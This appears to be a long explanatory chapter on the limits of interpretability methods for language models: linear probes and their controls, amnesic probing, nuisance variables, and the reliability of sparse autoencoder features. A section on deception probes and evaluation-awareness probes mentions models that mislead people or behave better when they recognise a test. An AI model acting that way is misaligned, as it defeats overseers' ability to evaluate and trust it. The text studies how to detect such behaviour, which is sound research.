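Attribution scores and counterfactuals describe how a network's output depends on its input, while probes describe the activations in between. If a probe accurately predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, its accuracy shows only that the label can be predicted from those activations. Each stronger claim, such as that the model knows the answer, needs further evidence.

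### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations contain the sentiment of a film review. They run a few thousand labelled reviews through the network, without changing its weights, and record the activations h₁ to h_d at one layer. On some of the reviews they fit the probe's own weights, one for each activation, so that the score

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

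is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. They then test the probe on the remaining reviews, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels it has already seen.

The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations of one class from those of the other. If positive reviews average (3, 1) and negative ones (1, 1), the weights are (2, 0). The two averages then score 6 and 2, so the threshold halfway between them is 4. If two new positive reviews score 5 and 3, and two new negative ones score 3.5 and 2, the probe gets three of the four right. Many papers report the AUROC instead of accuracy. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here that happens in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

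Other recipes also take into account how much the activations vary within each class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a direction can separate the two averages well and still make a poor probe if the activations within each class vary strongly along it. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this variation and usually produces different weights. One network can therefore have several "sentiment directions" at the same layer, depending on the recipe.

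### Four claims that one accuracy can suggest

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The label is decodable | Accuracy on new data, compared with always guessing the commonest label |
| The network computed it | Comparison with control labels, the raw input and randomised networks |
| The network uses it | A change in the output when someone removes or alters the information |
| The score measures the concept | Tests that vary the concept and its usual companions separately |

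A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, shows that some of the first three claims can be true while others are false. Let its activations be h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and its output f = h₁. A probe can read x₂ from h₂ without error, but the network only copied x₂ from the input, and its output does not depend on x₂.

If the label is instead "exactly one input is 1", no linear probe on these activations gets more than three of the four combinations right. A probe with a hidden unit of its own gets all four, because it can calculate h₁ + h₂ − 2 · max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The probe has then done the computation itself, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the network did. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, but even a linear probe can learn a lot by itself.

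### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Run" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared, whether as a noun or a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

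A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would look equally informative if only their accuracy on the real tags were reported. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to read from its activations.

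*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own prompt-based probe predicted 74.5% of the random labels correctly and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The objection is good because a random label is still a function of the word, and the activations usually contain the word's identity. Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe could have reached its accuracy by memorising words.

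The right control for a probe depends on what else could explain its accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected more than position.

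### Comparison with randomised networks

Control tasks test the probe. To find out whether training gave the network something for the probe to read, one can run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. The untrained BERT described earlier, whose activations still predicted sentiment, suggests such a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a formal procedure. Let T be the probe's accuracy on the real network. The researcher builds B copies with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and records the accuracies T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

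p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the trained network as one more draw from the null hypothesis, and keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of copies B. The number of copies limits how small p can get. The minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 copies and 1/101, or about 0.0099, with 100.

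The paper applies the test to three tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first task, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over the words of each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained network were much more accurate than random guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomly reinitialised networks at any layer. Their advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers.

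This result means that the probes' better-than-chance accuracy isn't evidence that training taught BERT about sentiment, though BERT may still have learned about it. A network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews. That is enough to classify many sentences correctly. A better test of what BERT computes would use sentences in which single words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as "not bad at all".

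The second task was to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only in those layers did it remain significantly higher than in the randomised networks. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already available from the words themselves and is still present after they pass through random layers, so only the difference in accuracy between the trained network and the random ones can be credited to training.

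The third task repeated a well-known experiment on whether language models contain a map of the world. Probes used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each piece of a word before any other processing, and had random weights only in the layers after them.

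The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small in practical terms, because the random networks differed very little from one another. Most of the "map" that the probe found was already in the embeddings, and the later layers added a modest amount.

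What the comparison measures depends on which weights are random. With trained embeddings, it isolates what the later layers add. If the embeddings had been random too, it would have measured everything the model learned about places, whether in the embeddings or in later layers. If a paper reports only "better than a random network", readers can't tell which of these it tested.

### Removing the information

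A network may compute information that plays no part in its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

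BERT started at about 94% accuracy, which is high because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
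| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that decodable information can go unused.

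The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for parts of speech, where removing the property damaged its word predictions far more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. To remove these relations, they had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When they gave the correct grammatical relation back to the network and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, whereas it recovered fully for coarse parts of speech. Deleting the grammatical relations had therefore also destroyed other information.

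A null result needs the same care, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network might still read the property nonlinearly. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were larger than those from removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries to some extent when predicting a missing word.

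This kind of test is needed even when a probe's score is statistically significant. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a language model will abandon its answer, then removed them in three models. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, well above the score with shuffled labels, but removing it had no effect. Removing another, which scored 0.710, also had no effect. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general threshold, and the paper does not propose one.

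### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls this companion a nuisance and shows with a two-line example why accuracy can't reveal it. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if it praises the food. Compare the scores

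s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5 on s₂, and the others score 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, which gives them an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when someone rewrites the sentence about the food.

This matters whenever people compare scores instead of only sorting reviews into two groups. Suppose two restaurants each have their service praised in half of their reviews, but all of the first restaurant's reviews praise the food and none of the second's do. The average of s₂ is 1 for the first restaurant and 0.5 for the second, so the first appears to have better service.

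Klein measured how often this happens with real probes on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He trained many linear probes at different layers on examples where the target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. He then edited test texts to change only the nuisance and compared the shift in the probe's score with the gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no average shift, and 1 means changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target would. The table gives the range for Qwen among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. For negation, it instead covers all probes within 0.01 of the best.

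| Target | Nuisance | Shift from changing the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Food | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative sentiment in Amazon reviews | First-person wording | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative sentiment in Amazon reviews | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Someone choosing among the biography probes by accuracy could therefore pick one more than four times as sensitive to gender as another. Slightly higher accuracy was not a reliable sign of a better probe either, since the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

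The main cause was the probe's training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person wording is almost unrelated to sentiment, appearing in 66% of negative and 68% of positive reviews. Negation is much more common in negative reviews, at 64% against 30%. Yet when Klein built the same 90% correlation into the training examples, probes picked up first-person wording at least as strongly as negation. When he balanced the examples so that target and nuisance were unrelated, the average shift for biographies and Amazon reviews fell to within 0.08 of zero.

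For restaurant reviews, balanced training still left shifts of up to 0.28 in Qwen. The directions for service and food point partly the same way in these activations, so a score along one also partly measures the other. A small average can also hide shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. With balanced training, the typical edit to a review's food sentence moved the service score up or down by 0.25.

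Researchers who can't balance their data can still change how they choose a probe. Klein picked the probe that did best on development examples where target and nuisance disagreed, such as reviews with good food and bad service. This reduced sensitivity to the nuisance wherever the usual choice was sensitive, and average AUROC fell by at most 0.012. Adding candidate probes trained after deleting the nuisance's direction reduced the sensitivity further. Doing well on those examples doesn't prove that a probe is valid, because a probe meant to detect good service could rank them perfectly by measuring only bad food.

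The edits are the weakest part of the study. Language models wrote most of them and judged all of them. Two other models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as having changed the meaning or broken the text. The study also tests only nuisances that Klein thought of in advance. All such evidence has this limit, so he treats passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

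### Reading a probe's weights

Some researchers look at the weights themselves to find out which activations contain the information. Neuroscientists made the same mistake with brain recordings, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained. Suppose one channel records a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat:

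x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

| | Signal s | Heartbeat d | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Channel 1 reads 6 in both trials, so it can't distinguish them. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly. The best decoder therefore has weights (1, −1), which are equally large even though channel 2 contains no signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

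In a second example, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because channel 2 helps to cancel noise in channel 1, and it reaches a correlation of 0.92. The opposite error is to assume that a channel with zero weight contains no signal. If two channels contain the same signal, a decoder can put all its weight on one of them.

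Haufe and colleagues give a correction for linear decoders. To find out where the decoded signal appears, one calculates how each channel varies together with the decoder's output. For a single output this is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels. If the signal has variance 1 and the heartbeat, independent of it, has variance 4, then

Σw = [5 4; 4 4] · (1, −1) = (1, 0)

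which correctly places the signal in channel 1 only. A brain–computer interface should still use the weights (1, −1), because its job is to extract the signal, not to locate it.

The same argument applies to probes, with activations in place of channels. A neuron with a large weight might only help the probe cancel something irrelevant, so ranking neurons by weight can pick out the wrong ones. The corrected values show which neurons vary with the probe's output, but not which ones the network uses. If the probe has picked up a nuisance variable, the corrected values will also pick out neurons that vary with that variable.

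### When a representation counts as a belief

Probes for truth raise all these problems at once. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly matches the truth.
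- Coherence: it gives compatible answers to related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth, because researchers can only measure it on statements whose truth they already know. Among such statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe. An early truth probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was right on more than 80% of a set of statements about common facts, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated versions, accuracy fell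 to between 40% and 60%, even after the probe had trained on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently found something that accompanied truth in the original sentences.

One can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs shouldn't make both "even" and "odd" likely. Coherence alone can't identify truth, since "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. However, uniformity doesn't require a single direction for truth, because a more complicated method of reading beliefs would also satisfy the condition if it worked across subjects.

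The hardest condition to test is whether the model uses the representation. If someone edits a grammatical representation from singular to plural, the next verb should change from "is" to "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because the model's output also depends on its goal. A model with the goal of misleading people needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest model does, but uses them to produce different output.

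Herrmann and Levinstein require a uniform representation of belief for a practical reason. A representation that changed unpredictably from subject to subject wouldn't help anyone find out what a model believes about a new question. A philosopher could object that people have beliefs whether or not anyone can find a uniform representation of them in their brains, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require one. So a model that fails the test might still have beliefs in some broader sense, but a probe wouldn't be a dependable way to read them.

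### Probes for deception

Herrmann and Levinstein note that measuring a model's beliefs could help to detect deception, since we could compare what the model represents as true with its answers. But the two can differ without deception. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open language models after their initial training on text with versions further trained as assistants. In every model, probes could tell true from false statements, including statements with negations, with accuracy at or near the maximum. Yet several of the initial models gave answers that didn't reflect this information, though they had no apparent reason to lie. The further training fixed the problem.

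Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, further training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. Simple classifiers based on short sequences of words also separated the texts well, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had computed anything sophisticated about authorship.

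When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model may be lying, it may have failed to use information it represents, or the probe may have detected something other than truth. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor should also test a deception probe on honest mistakes, fiction and role-play, where a model writes false sentences but isn't deceiving anyone.

The wording of the training prompts is another source of error. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for whether a language model represents that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. Researchers usually build such a probe by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each framing, combined them into 36 pairs,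 and kept the text of the tasks inside them identical.

The 36 pairs led to contradictory conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one pair, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Twenty-one pairs gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within this range. Each pair's trend was largely the same when Noël used different halves of the test items, so the trends came from the wording and not from random variation in the items, although a mixture of signs could easily arise by chance with only four models.

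The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular). Two built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked the direction only with new tasks would have found it extremely reliable, because that check doesn't vary the wording.

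The usual test data made the probes look better than they were. A classifier that only counted words in the prompts could separate the "testing" examples from the "deployment" examples with an AUROC of 0.993, because most of the testing examples were multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples were real requests. Noël also built directions from randomly flipped labels, so that they contained no information about evaluation. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the usual method reports the best score over all layers. He found a similar problem with probes for refusal, which predict whether a request is harmful.

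His results concern this way of building probes, and he doesn't claim that models fail to represent that they are being tested. One of the two published trends remained after the only correction he could apply to it, with its correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. The main figures come from one family of four models. Two other families showed the same problems to different degrees.

More test items wouldn't have helped, because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël calculates that a fair comparison would need about nine pairs of framings if the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, and possibly many more if they differ less. Researchers use the same subtraction to build truthfulness probes, so a deception probe built from one set of instructions to lie needs this check too. It might respond to the instruction "give a false answer" and miss a model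 that misleads someone without being told to.

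## Learned features and whether they belong to the network

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It finds directions that recur in a network's activations, and people then work out what each direction might mean by reading the text that activates it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers had applied it to models with billions of weights. An autoencoder will produce a set of directions from almost any activations, so finding directions that look meaningful doesn't by itself show that the network uses them in its computation.

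### From activations to learned features

The method assumes that each vector of activations h is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

The list contains many more directions than h has dimensions, but on any one input nearly all the strengths a are 0. For a headline about a tennis final, the few active directions might stand for tennis, championships and England. The autoencoder is meant to recover the directions f from the activations alone.

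Its encoder turns the activations into strengths z, and its decoder uses these to rebuild the activations:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe for one learned feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to 0. Some designs replace the second term with a hard limit. TopK, for instance, keeps only the k largest strengths.

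Suppose h has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1) and 5 · (0.6, 0.8). The total strengths are 7 and 5, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. If the dictionary had room for only two directions, whether (0.6, 0.8) was one of them would depend on how often activations like (3, 4) occurred in the training text.

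### Testing a description of a feature

Dictionaries often contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) takes 200 random features and collects, for each feature, up to 15 passages on which it is most active. GPT-4o-mini reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate GPT-4o-mini then sees the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. A variant called fuzzing highlights individual words and asks the model whether the feature is active on them.

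The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts where a feature is active. It doesn't measure whether the network learned the feature or uses it. A feature that is active only on the word "tasks" can get a perfect score, even though anyone could build the same detector from the text without a network.

### What a learned feature is a statistic of

The rule for calculating a feature's strength came from a fit, which depended on more than the network:

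zⱼ(x) = F(network, training text, autoencoder design, seed; x)

A claim such as "this network has a feature for legal citations" is about the network alone. To support it, researchers must show that the feature would still appear with a different text, design or seed, but would not appear in a network that had learned nothing. They have tested this by changing one factor at a time.

### Autoencoders on randomised transformers

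Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

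For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues retested two smaller models with autoencoders trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 100 million, and got similar results. The randomised versions of small models scored relatively low, however. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and others, who saw a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers.

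Such features can arise without any learning because each word still has its own pattern of activations in a randomised network, which is also why probes work on these networks. For example, one feature of a randomised network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The feature reflects a real pattern in the text, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

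Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the score misses. For each feature they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that is active on one token only and 3 for one that is equally active on eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the randomised networks it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched a short description. Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary, but it suggests which features are worth taking seriously. A feature that is active on "judge", "verdict" and "appeal" is better evidence of learning than one that is active only on "judge".

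### Different seeds on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same network with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They then matched the features of one autoencoder one-to-one with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

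Two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, with 32,000 features, the overlap was 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the penalty on total strength were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies that used the penalty with smaller dictionaries had found overlaps above 90%.

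An overlap of 42% is still far more than chance would produce. Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The network and the text therefore determine a good part of the dictionary, but the seed determines much of the rest.

The unshared features were often interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it was active with a score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A lawyer could still use the feature to find such citations, as with a probe. But it is hard to argue that the feature is one of the network's basic parts when a dictionary trained from a different random start lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not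 a complete list of the features that the network "truly" uses.

The best reply to this result is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature of one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the other 95. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

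Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often and less strongly. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Unstable features also tended to detect surface features of the text, with 38.9% of their descriptions mentioning substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

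Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. One can describe any colour on a screen as a mixture of red, green and blue, or start from three other colours and cover nearly the same range. Both sets are valid, and an algorithm returning one of them in one run would not show that the screen's colours really consist of that set. The same may be true of parts of a network's activations.

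This reply should reassure someone who wants a good overall summary of the activations. It is less reassuring for an auditor looking for signs of deception, because the unstable features are the rarer ones and deception may be rare in the training text. The auditor can at least check whether a feature reappears across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from features that recurred, and these explained almost as much variance as ordinary dictionaries.

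### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, if it has any. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a direction as recovered if some learned feature had a similarity above 0.8 with it. They also calculated the explained variance, the R² of the reconstructed activations.

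When all the directions were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200, so the activations contained enough information, and the other designs failed because of how they were fitted. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems true of real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

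The directions that the autoencoders recovered were almost all among the most common, so the low percentages overstate how badly they did. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder could therefore miss most of the directions and still describe much of the usual activity. The equal-frequency result is stronger evidence against the autoencoders, because there they explained two thirds of the variance without finding the directions at all. With 3,200 learned directions in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to most activations, whether or not the learned directions are the true ones.

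The synthetic directions were active independently of one another, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. But the synthetic data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because they have one active direction for every five dimensions, while the paper's most detailed comparison on real data allowed about one for every 14. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the directions best.

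### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to the real activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and trained dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three that could not learn freely:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
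- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random and never change. The autoencoder learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

If high scores require learned directions and learned activation patterns, these versions should do badly. The headline scores are 0.87 for these versions against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a label, such as a person's profession. Causal editing is an attempt to change one fact about a word inside the network, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

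The headline takes the best constrained version for each test. The full results for the BatchTopK design are more mixed:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than doing nothing, and well below the trained autoencoder's 0.72.

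The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one on causal editing, but its directions were not really random. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, so it could turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to raise its similarity to some true feature from zero to 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but a direction could still match a feature partly, and well enough to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a true feature, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64.

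The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have a trained encoder, so a match between their features and short descriptions is unsurprising. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 in that version. That is still a lot for random activation patterns, so a few attractive examples from a dictionary are weak evidence of learning, since a random dictionary also contains thousands of such examples.

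Sparse probing is the clearest case of a score that fails to show learning. Autoencoders with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 and those with a frozen decoder scored 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. Some of the 73,728 features will match a label by luck, and random combinations of a trained network's activations still contain what the network has learned. The frozen versions therefore test whether the autoencoder learned anything, while Heap and colleagues' randomised transformers test whether the network did.

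The comparison shows that an autoencoder can score well on these tests without having found the network's own features. Trained autoencoders may still find some of those features. Across two language models and three layers, the trained versions did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

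Small gaps on these tests are also hard to interpret because the tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders and the source of the sparse probing test. Two measures other than sparse probing failed several of his checks, and he recommends against using them. When he repeated the remaining measures on the same autoencoder, the results varied more than researchers had assumed.

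*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can score well before its dictionary of features is stable. The paper compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on 5 million rebuilt the activations of Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as the reference. But for one design, only 2% of their features closely matched a feature in the reference, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. Interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. A researcher who stopped training when the scores levelled off would therefore have a dictionary whose individual features were still changing.

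### Features that recur across sizes and texts

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that networks have features of their own. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that all combinations of K directions occur in sufficient variety. Under some other technical conditions, they prove that no other list can describe the activations with fewer directions per input. A shorter list must use at least 2K directions for some inputs.

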